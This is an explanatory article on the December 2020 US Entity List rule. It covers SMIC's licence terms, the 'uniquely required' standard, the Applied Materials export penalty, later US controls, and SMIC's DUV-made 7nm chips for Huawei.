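# The US Entity List additions of December 2020: SMIC, DJI and 75 others

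## What the December 2020 rule said and whom it listed

On 18 December 2020 the US Commerce Department added 77 companies, research institutes, universities and individuals to the Entity List, its list of foreign parties to which nobody may send items covered by US export rules without a licence. Sixty of the 77 were in mainland China and Hong Kong. Most of the attention went to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, and DJI, one of the world's largest drone makers. Officials wanted to keep SMIC from producing the most advanced chips, but it later made some for the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, so the exact terms of the listing matter more than they seemed to at the time.

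### The Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, keeps the Entity List. According to its *Entity List* page, BIS first published the list in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since widened to include any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests.

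An interagency body, the End-User Review Committee, decides which parties to add to the list. Commerce chairs it, State, Defense and Energy are members, and Treasury joins where appropriate. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a party is involved in such activity, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. Adding a party takes a majority vote, but removing or changing an entry takes a unanimous one, so a single department can keep a company on the list even if all the others want to remove it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* still has the same voting rules. BIS does not have to invite public comment before it lists a party, though the party can ask to be removed afterwards. The December 2020 rule also removed four names, including Ben Gurion University in Israel, which had been on the list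 since the month the list began.

A listing requires others to get a licence before sending covered items to the listed party. It is not a ban, and it does not apply to what the listed party sells. For all 77, the requirement covers every item "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines which items those are. They include anything physically in the United States and anything of US origin, wherever it is. Foreign-made goods are covered if controlled US parts or software make up more than a set share of their value. That share is 25 percent for most destinations, including China, and 10 percent for a few embargoed countries. Certain foreign goods made directly from specified US technology are also covered, even if they contain no American parts.

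Take a machine built in Europe and worth $10 million, with $2 million of controlled American components. The US share is 20 percent, so on that ground alone the maker could ship it to a listed Chinese company without asking Washington. With $3 million of such components it would need a licence. (The current regulations have exceptions with no minimum share for some chipmaking equipment, but BIS added those later.)

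Within that boundary, even ordinary items, such as a box of American printer paper, need a licence if they are going to a listed party. Mayer Brown's *US Imposes Technology Transfer and Export Restrictions on Dozens of Chinese Companies* (2020) says the requirement applies whether the listed company is the purchaser, an intermediary or the final user.

### Foundries, nodes and lithography

BIS wrote SMIC's terms in chipmaking language that it did not define. SMIC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. It is well behind the industry leader, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

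A node is a generation of manufacturing process, named in nanometres, such as 28nm, 14nm or 7nm. Smaller numbers mean newer processes that pack more transistors into the same area. The numbers once tracked a physical dimension on the chip but no longer do, so a legal threshold at 10 nanometres refers to an industry label rather than a measured size.

Lithography draws the circuit on a chip. A machine projects the image of a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, and the exposed pattern guides the etching that follows. The factory repeats this for layer after layer. Shorter wavelengths of light can draw finer lines. The deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines relevant here use light at 193nm, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5nm. EUV is the straightforward way to make the smallest nodes. A factory that has only DUV can still get finer lines than one exposure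 allows by building a single layer in several printing or etching steps, a technique called multi-patterning. This takes longer, and each extra step adds a risk of ruining the chip. The rule names EUV but does not mention DUV.

### From the September letters to the December rule

BIS first acted against SMIC three months before the listing. In a letter dated 25 September 2020, it told suppliers that they needed licences to export certain products to SMIC, because it saw too great a risk that the Chinese military would end up benefiting from them. In Bloomberg's *U.S. Imposes Restrictions on Exports to China's Top Chipmaker*, one person familiar with the negotiations described the letter as a compromise among the Defense Department, Commerce and the administration's moderates. The letter also reversed Commerce's earlier position. Earlier that year, the department had told exporters who applied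 for licences to sell to SMIC that they didn't need them, according to three people cited in Fox Business' *U.S. tightens exports to China's chipmaker SMIC, citing risk of military use*, a Reuters report. SMIC at first said that it had received no official notice. By early October, it had confirmed that some of its suppliers had received the letters, according to Caixin's *Chinese Chipmaker SMIC Confirms U.S. Export Curbs* (2020).

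The letters covered fewer items than an Entity List listing would. Kevin Wolf, an export-control lawyer and former senior Commerce official, told Bloomberg that military end-use rules cover only a subset of US-origin items, while the Entity List covers all of them and some foreign items. The Defense Department then put SMIC on its own blacklist of alleged Chinese military companies, which concerned investors rather than suppliers. Alper, Shepardson and Pamuk (2020), in *U.S. blacklists dozens of Chinese firms including SMIC*, reported for Reuters that it would bar Americans from buying SMIC's shares from late 2021.

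The Entity List rule took effect on 18 December, and BIS published it in the Federal Register on 22 December (85 FR 83416). Goods already on their way to a port of export on 22 December could still be exported under the previous terms.

### Whom it listed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) names all 77 parties. It lists 59 under China and one, SMIC's Hong Kong company, under Hong Kong. Of the other 17, four are in Bulgaria, three in Russia, two each in Germany, Malta and Pakistan, one in Italy, and three in France, the United Arab Emirates or both. Satori Corporation is listed in both, so the 77 parties have 78 entries.

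Of the 60 Chinese entries in the rule, 25 are companies, 25 are research institutes of one state group, China State Shipbuilding Corporation (CSSC), five are universities and five are individuals. The companies include SMIC and ten companies related to it. If these 11 count as one, the rule listed at most 15 separate Chinese businesses. The number is often overstated because Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross spoke of 60 Chinese companies, as Alper and colleagues reported, and the phrase "60 Chinese firms" is still used.

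Press counts of the total differed at the time. Xinhua's *US move to blacklist 59 Chinese companies firmly opposed* (2020) gave 59, which matches the entries under China if the Hong Kong one is excluded. Telecoms.com's *China's biggest chipmaker added to Entity List* gave 61. A lawyers' note on JD Supra gave "60 companies in China" and wrongly named CSSC itself among the targets. As Mayer Brown pointed out, the rule does not list the shipbuilding group's parent company. It lists only the institutes and one of the group's shipyards.

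Legally, a listing applies to the party that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names and does not automatically cover the rest of its corporate family, which is why SMIC takes up 11 places. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that would have extended listings to affiliates. It suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027.

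Only about a fifth of the 60 Chinese names are connected to the chip industry, and very few of the 60 make chips. The SMIC group is the only foundry business among them, and not all of its 11 entries look like factories. One is a holding company, one has the alias "Suzhou Design Center", and the Hong Kong company's address is a suite on the thirtieth floor of an office tower. Outside the group, the closest to chip companies are ROFS Microsystems and Tianjin Micro Nano Manufacturing, which BIS listed over stolen trade secrets.

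### The reasons BIS gave

BIS listed SMIC because of China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian industry and the armed forces share technology, and because of evidence of dealings between SMIC and "entities of concern" in China's military industry. BIS did not set out that evidence in the rule.

BIS listed DJI with three others on human rights grounds: AGCU Scientech, China National Scientific Instruments and Materials, and Kuang-Chi Group. The committee found that the four had enabled wide-scale abuses inside China through abusive genetic collection or high-technology surveillance, "and/or" had helped exports that aid repressive regimes abroad. The rule does not specify which of the four did what. Ross said in a U.S. Department of Commerce statement that the administration, which had already listed nearly 50 entities over the treatment of minorities in Xinjiang, was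 now applying the same principles to the rest of China, including Tibet, and to governments abroad that were importing these practices.

BIS added five companies to the Entity List over activities in the South China Sea. China Communications Construction Company had reclaimed land at Mischief Reef, which an international tribunal in The Hague ruled in 2016 was inside the Philippines' exclusive economic zone. The other four are shipbuilders, which BIS linked to China's unlawful maritime claims and to the intimidation of neighbouring states.

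BIS listed the largest group for acquiring, or trying to acquire, US-origin items for programmes of the People's Liberation Army. This group consists of the 25 CSSC institutes, three universities (Beijing Institute of Technology and two in Nanjing) and two companies. BIS made a more serious accusation against Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, which it accused of directly participating in the development and production of advanced weapons.

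Tianjin University, ROFS Microsystems, Tianjin Micro Nano Manufacturing and the five individuals are all connected to one case. US prosecutors had indicted the five in 2015 on charges of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets from two American companies, Avago and Skyworks. The most unusual entry is NucTech, which makes cargo scanners. The US government listed it on the grounds that its equipment isn't good enough, which it said weakens cargo checks and raises the risk of nuclear material being smuggled through.

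Most of the 17 parties outside China were listed for reasons unrelated to China. Five had supplied aircraft parts to Mahan Air, an Iranian airline under US sanctions. Seven took part in an effort to get radiation-hardened and other sensitive electronics to Russia through a Bulgarian front company. Two in Pakistan had bought, or tried to buy, goods for parties already on the list, and three in Malta and the United Arab Emirates had falsified information to divert American goods.

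### Four licence policies

Exporters need a licence to supply any of the 77 entities with any item subject to the EAR, and the usual exceptions don't apply. The entities differ in how officials review licence applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant makes a strong case. Under case-by-case review, they start with no presumption and consider whether the sale would harm US security or foreign policy.

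| Listed parties | Number | Licence policy in December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC and ten related companies | 11 | Presumption of denial for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm and below, EUV included; case-by-case review for everything else |
| DJI, AGCU Scientech, China National Scientific Instruments and Materials, Kuang-Chi Group | 4 | Presumption of denial, except case-by-case review for items needed against infectious disease |
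| Geo Research and Link Lines, both in Pakistan | 2 | The review criteria for certain nuclear end-uses |
| All the others | 60 | Presumption of denial for all items |

The 60 entities in the bottom row, which fall under the plain presumption of denial, comprise 45 Chinese entities and 15 parties in Europe, Russia and the Emirates. The rule also lists 60 Chinese entities in total, but that count includes the 11 SMIC companies and DJI's group of four, which are not in the bottom row.

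SMIC got gentler terms than DJI or any of the shipbuilding institutes. A supplier who wanted to sell it a machine for older chips had to apply for a licence, but the application faced no presumption of denial. The severity of the restriction on SMIC therefore depended on how officials interpreted the phrase "uniquely required". Mayer Brown observed that the Trump administration had granted a number of licences even under a presumption of denial.

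In December 2024, BIS replaced SMIC's 2020 license review policy with a presumption of denial for all items, subject to a narrower case-by-case exception (Holland & Knight, 2024).

### What officials intended, and the replies

Senior Commerce officials briefed reporters on the day of the listing, and Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* has the fullest account. One official called the restrictions on SMIC preemptive, saying the company was mainly producing at older nodes and did not yet have the technology for smaller ones. The official said SMIC "certainly would need a U.S. tool" to start producing at 10nm or less, and called that threshold "a forward-looking technology redline".

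This reasoning is incomplete because the official's remark addresses only whether SMIC needed a US tool to get below 10nm, not whether the same tool had other uses. A tool that SMIC also needed at 14nm or 28nm would not be "uniquely required" and would go to case-by-case review, so the redline would not hold.

Another official told the reporters that Commerce had "hard evidence" of SMIC's clients using its chips to support the Chinese military. The official said months of talks with the company had not produced a solution, but Commerce wanted to keep talking and was also pressing allied governments to adopt similar restrictions. In a September statement carried by Fox Business, SMIC had already denied any relationship with the Chinese military and said it made nothing "for any military end-users or end-uses". The denial covers uses as well as customers, so it contradicts the official's account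 unless SMIC didn't know where its chips ended up. Commerce gave the reporters no documents, and an outsider can't settle the question from the two sides' statements.

Wang Wenbin, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, immediately called the listing oppression of foreign companies and promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese ones. China's Commerce Ministry said on Saturday that the United States had "abused" export controls. Bloomberg Law's *China Vows Countermeasures on U.S. Sanctions Against Its Firms* (2020) treated that statement as a threat of retaliation.

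SMIC's shares fell 5.2 percent in Hong Kong on the day of the announcement. Two days later the company said that it firmly opposed the decision, repeated that it had no military business, and said it expected no material harm to its operations or finances in the short term. But in a filing with the Shanghai exchange, covered in Bloomberg's *SMIC Sees Impact on Advanced Chip Research From U.S. Blacklist* (2020), it predicted a "major adverse impact" on its research at 10nm and below. Analysts at Cinda Securities in Beijing forecast that development of those processes would stop completely, according to Zhang's *SMIC's Inclusion in US Trade Blacklist to Blight Its 10nm-and-Under Chip Businesses* (2020).

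## What equipment SMIC could still buy

Most of the machines a factory needs at 7nm also work at 14nm or 28nm. BIS applied its presumption of denial only to items "uniquely required" for production at 10nm and below, so what SMIC could still buy depended on how officials treated machines that worked at both older and newer nodes. BIS had not defined "uniquely required" in the rule or elsewhere in the regulations.

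### The "uniquely required" test

Two months after the listing, the law firm Orrick tried to interpret "uniquely required" in *The New "Uniquely Required" Standard of U.S. Export Licensing Policy for SMIC* (2021). It started from "required", which the EAR define, at least for technology. Under that definition, technology is required only if it is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching a specified level of performance.

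Orrick gives the example of a car that can travel at 300 miles per hour. The car needs tyres, fuel and an engine, but only the engine is "required" in the regulatory sense, because only the engine is peculiarly responsible for the speed. It is still "required" if it also runs at 50 or 400 miles per hour. The word "uniquely" would be redundant unless it narrowed this further, so a "uniquely required" engine would be one that runs at 300 miles per hour and at no other speed.

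On that reading, a chipmaking item faces the presumption of denial only if it is peculiarly responsible for production at 10nm or below and has no use at larger nodes.

An EUV scanner clearly meets the first condition because it prints the finest lines. Whether it meets the second is less obvious, since it could in principle print coarser lines too, however wasteful that would be. BIS removed the doubt by naming EUV in the rule, which therefore covers the scanner.

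An etcher cuts the printed pattern into the wafer, and an ion implanter fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. If SMIC could run the same model of either machine at 28nm, 14nm and 7nm, the application would go to case-by-case review. The machine may be indispensable at 7nm, and a very precise etcher might even count as peculiarly responsible for 7nm production, but it fails the second condition because it also works at 28nm.

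Exporters asked BIS whether this was right and got two contradictory answers from the same senior official. On one occasion, the official told industry representatives that an item for nodes both above and below 10nm would get case-by-case review. On another, the official described "uniquely required" items as those that can get a factory to 10nm and below but can also work at larger nodes.

| Tool | Narrow reading (Orrick, and the official's first answer) | Wide reading (the official's second answer) |
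|---|---|---|
| EUV scanner | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Etcher or ion implanter that works at 28nm, 14nm and 7nm | Case-by-case review | Presumption of denial |

Most of a factory's equipment falls in the bottom row. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported in *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* that nearly all equipment for 10nm and below can also make chips at 14nm and above. Industry sources told CSIS that the reuse rate between these nodes sometimes exceeds 90 percent. The presumption of denial therefore applied to very little equipment under the narrow reading, but would have applied to almost everything on an advanced production line under the wide one.

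The narrow reading fits the rule's wording better. It also fits what BIS officials told exporters, which was that they aimed to catch a very limited set of chokepoint technologies. But it doesn't fit the "redline" at 10nm that Commerce officials described on the day of the listing. According to CSIS, suppliers pointed out in their applications that the equipment also worked at older nodes, and Commerce frequently approved the applications. CSIS attributed this to the training of licensing officers, who follow the text of a rule even when it poorly matches what the department's leaders say they want.

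EUV equipment was already largely out of SMIC's reach before the listing. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of complete EUV scanners, and the Trump administration had reportedly reached an informal agreement with the Dutch government in early 2020, months before the listing, to keep them out of China. If CSIS's industry sources are right that ASML had been poised to ship and that SMIC was planning to develop an EUV process with European laboratories, that agreement mattered a good deal. CSIS concluded that EUV equipment was almost the only thing the listing definitively blocked, and that SMIC could still legally acquire everything it needed for 7nm.

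### The licence figures for 2020–21

Between 9 November 2020 and 20 April 2021, BIS approved 188 licences for SMIC's suppliers, about 90 percent of the applications it received, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC*. Reuters put the licences' value at nearly $42 billion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released BIS's figures in October 2021.

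McCaul, who went on to chair the committee, has also said that BIS denied under 1 percent of applications. Both percentages are correct. Besides the 188 approvals, BIS denied one application and returned 17 without a decision ("without action"). Of those 206 applications, it approved 91 percent, returned 8 percent and denied half of one percent. McCaul's figure is the more misleading of the two if readers take it to mean that every other applicant got a licence. A supplier whose application is returned still has no right to ship, just as if BIS had denied it, unless BIS returned it because the sale needed no licence.

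SMIC can't have spent anything close to the $42 billion that BIS authorised in just over five months. SMIC called Applied Materials, a Californian company that is among the world's largest makers of chipmaking equipment, its most important business partner in the industry. Applied Materials sold SMIC about $1.4 billion worth of tools from 2016 to 2020, about a thirtieth of what BIS authorised. BIS stressed that approvals "do not represent actual shipments". A licence sets a ceiling on what a supplier may sell, and several rivals can each hold one for an order that only one of them will win.

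The period also opens 39 days before the listing, when SMIC's suppliers needed licences only for the narrower range of goods in the September letters, so some of the 188 approvals may have nothing to do with the Entity List. BIS called the figures an arbitrary snapshot, which is fair, although BIS had the rest of the data. Most of what SMIC bought was not subject to a presumption of denial, though Export Compliance Daily described both Huawei and SMIC as subject to one. The 90 percent approval rate is therefore about what one would expect under the narrow reading, rather than a sign that officials were ignoring their own policy.

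Industry sources told CSIS that after August 2021 officials typically denied nearly all applications to supply SMIC's most advanced facilities, although BIS had not changed the wording of SMIC's entry. Orrick had warned in February that the reviewing agencies could reject applications one by one under case-by-case review, or treat every export to SMIC as presumptively denied. The approval rate from the first five months is therefore a poor guide to later years, at least for the advanced sites. CSIS's sources did not describe the same change at SMIC's older factories.

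### Buying without a licence

SMIC could also lawfully get some equipment without anyone needing a licence. The largest category was equipment made outside the United States. CSIS reported that American toolmakers build a major portion of their machines in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, and that some of those machines were not subject to the EAR. Dutch and Japanese tools with little enough American content were also not subject to it.

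Suppliers could also keep shipping to any SMIC affiliate that BIS had not named. But moving a covered item within China from an unlisted company to a listed one requires a licence.

Applied Materials used all of these channels. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, which settled a case against the company in February 2026, records that Applied Materials had requested hundreds of licences for SMIC by the end of 2023, had shipped SMIC other goods that it understood to be outside the EAR, and had kept supplying unlisted affiliates. BIS brought no charges over this. SMIC also still had the 180 tools it had bought from the company between 2016 and 2020, most of which had needed no licence when they were shipped. Many of the 180 remain in operation.

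### The Applied Materials case

The charges concerned only ion implanters shipped through South Korea. Applied Materials built the core modules of its implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts. It normally shipped them straight to the customer's factory, where they went into an outer enclosure from Singapore.

In spring 2020, before BIS had taken any action against SMIC, Applied Materials' trade-compliance group began discussing what it called a "dual-build" process. Workers in Gloucester would partly build the modules, then send them to a subsidiary in South Korea with the parts needed to finish them. The Korean site, which until then had mainly refurbished used machines, would complete and test the modules and ship them to China. BIS's first letter about SMIC reached Applied Materials on 25 September. The next day a manager told staff that "we need to go into hyper drive on [South] Korea".

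Applied Materials also sought licences to ship directly from Gloucester, but the answers came slowly. In January 2021 another message warned that SMIC had several of Applied's competitors "knocking on their door, telling them that they can deliver now". Applied put its implanter sales to SMIC at $112 million to $150 million a year, and all its business with SMIC at more than $1 billion. SMIC was in a hurry too, and told Applied that implanters were the bottleneck in expanding one of its Beijing subsidiaries.

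The first Korean shipment went out in March 2021. By June 2022 the company had delivered the modules for 54 implanters, worth about $118 million. BIS counted each as a violation and added two attempted shipments worth $3.9 million apiece, for a total of 56 violations and about $126 million. One of the attempts was in November 2020, before the listing, so it violated the September letter rather than the Entity List restrictions.

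Whether any of this was illegal depended on the finished modules' country of origin. Applied Materials reasoned that the work in Korea had "substantially transformed" them into Korean products, and it believed that neither of the EAR's tests for foreign-made goods covered them. Its compliance staff drew up a checklist that relied heavily on hours of labour. The company's software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, and staff overrode the block whenever a shipment passed the checklist.

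BIS answered that the company had used the wrong test. "Substantial transformation" is a customs-law test of a product's origin, used for purposes such as duties, and the phrase does not appear in the EAR. Production had begun in Massachusetts, on an order from SMIC, and virtually all the parts had come from there. Adding American parts to a partly built American machine in Korea did not make the machine foreign-made. The 25 percent threshold therefore did not apply, because it covers only foreign-made goods, and labour would not have counted in the calculation anyway.

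BIS's position is hard to fault on these facts, since some of the modules sat in storage in Korea and left unchanged. But BIS did not say how much foreign work or how many foreign parts would make a tool foreign. It relied on there being "little or no" content from outside the United States. The order does not address companies in a very different position, such as one that designs a machine in California and builds it in Malaysia from parts bought around the world. No court has tested the reasoning, because Applied Materials settled and admitted the conduct. BIS treated the company's view of the law as a misunderstanding rather than a pretext.

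The penalty was $252.5 million. BIS (2026) described it as twice the value of the goods, which it said was the most the statute allows, and as the second-highest penalty it had ever imposed. When BIS announced the penalty, SMIC had had the 54 implanters for more than three and a half years. The company must also audit its export compliance twice, and BIS may ban its exports for three years if it fails to pay or to complete the audits. The compliance staff and senior executives responsible no longer work there.

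None of these machines was "uniquely required" for advanced chips on the narrow reading. Applied Materials could have sold them lawfully if BIS had approved its applications, and BIS was approving about nine in ten applications in those months. But the delay in getting approval held SMIC up, and Applied Materials was unwilling to wait because it feared losing the customer. Case-by-case review therefore did hinder SMIC, even though the high approval rate made it look like a formality.

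### How Washington responded

On 7 October 2022, in its first big change, the Biden administration stopped relying on the Entity List and applied new controls to China as a whole, whether or not BIS had named a particular factory. The controls covered advanced chipmaking equipment and sometimes spare parts, software updates, maintenance and expert advice. According to CSIS, the administration wanted to push Chinese chipmaking back to pre-14nm technology by forcing companies to shut their advanced lines or convert them to older products.

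For equipment that works at several nodes, the new rules relied partly on end use, meaning what the buyer intends to make with it. This test suits the etcher from the earlier example better than "uniquely required" did, because the same machine can be allowed in a 28nm factory and forbidden in a 7nm one. But the seller has to know what goes on inside the factory. In 2023, CSIS judged that these end-use restrictions were not working as intended, and that the matching Dutch and Japanese controls introduced that year had been needed earlier.

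BIS kept the "uniquely required" test until December 2024, when it replaced the test with a broader presumption of denial. For four years it had reviewed license applications for 28nm etchers case by case, but it now generally presumed they would be denied.

The affiliates rule of September 2025, now suspended, would extend a listing to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the latest extension of the suspension to the trade truce between the US and China. For now, an SMIC subsidiary that BIS has not named is not on the Entity List, even if SMIC owns all of it. The countrywide controls still apply to it.

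Foreign-made tools are the hardest for the United States to restrict because the machines and their makers are under other governments' jurisdiction. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026, would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' equipment, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026).

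The bill would also remove officials' discretion over some decisions about SMIC. As introduced, it would put every factory run by SMIC, its subsidiaries and its affiliates under restrictions like those of the Entity List, according to Rep. Baumgartner's office in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*. BIS suspended the affiliates rule in a trade negotiation, but it could not do the same with these restrictions. The original text also banned the sale of immersion DUV lithography and cryogenic etching tools anywhere in China. An amendment has since removed the etching tools from the ban, Tom's Hardware reported in *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

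European governments object to the United States telling them what their companies may sell. At a meeting on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the bill, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), and the EU's trade chief, Maros Sefcovic, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that limiting sales would only lead Chinese toolmakers to develop their own machines faster. His argument could still be right even though ASML has a lot to lose, since nearly a third of its revenue in 2025 came from China.

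The objections have led to one concession. ASML and others would need American permission to service restricted machines already in China, whereas an earlier version of the MATCH Act would have banned the work outright (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Politico called this a significant endorsement, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the MATCH Act's chances look good, but as of 4 December the text of the package had not yet appeared and the Act was not yet law.

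## SMIC's 7nm chips for Huawei

According to a customer, SMIC was producing 7nm chips by July 2021, seven months after the listing. Two years later, it was making 7nm chips for Huawei's flagship phone, using DUV scanners and no EUV machine.

Huawei needed a Chinese foundry because separate US controls had cut it off from its supplier, TSMC. BIS had put Huawei itself on the Entity List in May 2019, and in 2020 it extended the restrictions to chips that foreign foundries made for Huawei with American technology. SMIC was the most advanced foundry still available to Huawei.

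### Printing 7nm features with 193nm light

A standard formula gives the finest pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next, and the half-pitch is roughly the width of a line. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens focuses. Immersion scanners keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. k1 covers everything else, such as the mask and the light-sensitive coating. In a single exposure, k1 cannot physically go below 0.25, and a good factory gets to about 0.28.

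For a 193nm immersion scanner, the smallest half-pitch is 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or 40nm, so the smallest pitch it can print in one exposure is about 80nm. The finest wires in a 7nm chip have a pitch of around 40nm, so one exposure can print only half of them. An EUV scanner, with 13.5nm light and a numerical aperture of 0.33, can print them all in one exposure.

A factory without EUV can double the number of lines after printing them. It prints ridges at a pitch of 80nm, coats them with a thin film, etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the ridges, and then removes the ridges. Each ridge leaves two thin walls, so the pitch falls to 40nm. Repeating the process on those walls halves the pitch again. The method produces only long parallel lines, so the factory needs further exposures to cut them into a circuit, and it has to align each cut to within a few nanometres.

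In *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) count more than 80 lithography steps in a modern 7nm chip, with a dozen or so layers that need double or quadruple patterning. They estimate that Chinese factories use one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. The extra steps also add defects. If each one ruined 1% of chips, 30 extra steps would leave only 74% of them usable.

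TSMC was already mass-producing 7nm chips without EUV by 2018, and Huawei was one of its first customers for them. Intel also made 7nm products this way, according to James in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*. By the time BIS set its threshold at 10nm and named EUV, TSMC had been making chips below that threshold without EUV for two years.

### From a mining chip to the Mate 60 Pro

The first evidence of SMIC's 7nm chips appeared in July 2022, in TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*. TechInsights takes chips apart to learn how they were made. The last SMIC process it had seen was 14nm. The mining chip measured just 19.3 square millimetres, and MinerVa, the customer, dated its production to July 2021, according to SemiAnalysis' *China’s SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* (2022).

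A mining chip is an easy test of a new process because it is small and lacks the dense memory that a phone processor needs. If defects fall at random, the share of working chips (the yield) is e^(−area × defect density), so it drops exponentially as chips get bigger. With an average of one defect per two square centimetres, about 91 percent of 19.3 mm² chips would work, but only 59 percent of 107 mm² chips.

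The second figure is the size of the Kirin 9000S, the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro. Huawei launched the phone on 29 August 2023, while the US Commerce Secretary was visiting China. TechInsights measured the spacing of the processor's gates, fins and lowest wires and concluded that SMIC had made it on N+2, its second 7nm process. The processor was a much better demonstration than the mining chip because it had the dense memory and a 5G modem on the same piece of silicon.

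Huawei went back a generation in manufacturing to get its processor made in China. TSMC had made the Kirin 9000 at 5nm, while SMIC made its successor, the Kirin 9000S, at 7nm. The 9000S is only 2 percent larger than the 105 mm² Kirin 9000, but SMIC's features were coarser, so a similar area would hold fewer transistors.

### The Kirin 9030 and 9050

Huawei used N+2 for two more processors before moving to N+3 with the Kirin 9030, in the Mate 80 series. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) classed N+3 as a 7nm process, denser than N+2 but much less dense than the 5nm processes that TSMC and Samsung sell. Observers had earlier speculated that the Kirin 9030 was a 5nm chip.

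*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), published in June for the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives detailed measurements of the chip. The measured pitches fit the formula closely. The last column below gives the pitch that the scanner would have to print before any doubling.

| Layer in the Kirin 9030 | Final pitch | Likely method | Pitch the scanner prints |
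|---|---|---|---|
| Middle wiring (metal 4 to 6) | 80–82nm | Single exposure | 80–82nm |
| Metal 2 | 40nm | Doubling | 80nm |
| Metal 1 | 38nm | Doubling | 76nm |
| Metal 0, the lowest wires | 32.5nm | Quadrupling | 130nm |
| Transistor fins | 32nm | Quadrupling | 128nm |

Double patterning would not have been enough for metal 0, because the scanner would have had to print a 65nm pitch. That requires a k1 of 0.23, which is below the physical minimum.

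N+3 has 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of N6, a TSMC process from the 7nm generation that does use EUV. The 32.5nm wires are also tighter than the 36nm wires in the chips Intel now ships on 18A, its newest process. Ahmad and Wagner call that comparison cherry-picked because those wires only connect parts of a single cell. Overall, N+3 is 38 percent less dense than the high-density version of 18A.

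The Kirin 9030 is also inefficient. Apple's low-power core does 20 percent more integer work than the Kirin's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's core design rather than SMIC's process. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* mocked the excitement over N+3, pointing out that SMIC was four years behind in 2023 and is now six years behind. SMIC could have made real progress and still fallen further behind, because the leaders have moved faster.

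Huawei launched its next chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, in September 2026. Within weeks, the technology channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice one open and reported finding two dies (pieces of silicon) bonded face to face, according to Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. The upper die, which holds most of the computing circuits, apparently uses SMIC's N+3 process, and the lower one, which holds the cache, the older N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. Huawei says transistor density rose 53.5 percent over the previous generation, but stacking puts two layers of transistors over the same area. If Geekerwan is right about the processes, SMIC did not print anything finer than it had for the Kirin 9030.

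### What a teardown leaves open

A teardown reveals a chip's structures, materials and dimensions, but it cannot identify the machines that made them, as Abt explained for TechInsights in *SMIC's Next Generation Process* after the mining-chip discovery. Ahmad and Wagner could distinguish double patterning from quadruple patterning, but they could not determine the wavelength of light used. The belief that SMIC has no EUV scanner is consistent with the measurements, but it rests mainly on the fact that the only seller has not been allowed to ship one to China.

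A laboratory cannot learn the yield, cost or volume from a phone bought in a shop, because it sees only chips that worked. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the complete set of masks, which helps in judging how complicated SMIC's N+3 process is, but it doesn't show how many wafers the company throws away.

### Volume, yield and cost

Huawei announced in October 2026 that it had shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. Huawei did not break the figure down by process, but it is far too large for laboratory-scale production.

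Making chips for 100 million products might have taken roughly 9,000 to 12,000 of SMIC's wafers a month over the 38 months since the Mate 60 Pro. A standard 300mm wafer has room for about 600 dies of 107 mm², or 450 of 140 mm², the approximate size of the Kirin 9030. If every product had one such chip and half the dies worked, the total would be between 330,000 and 450,000 wafers.

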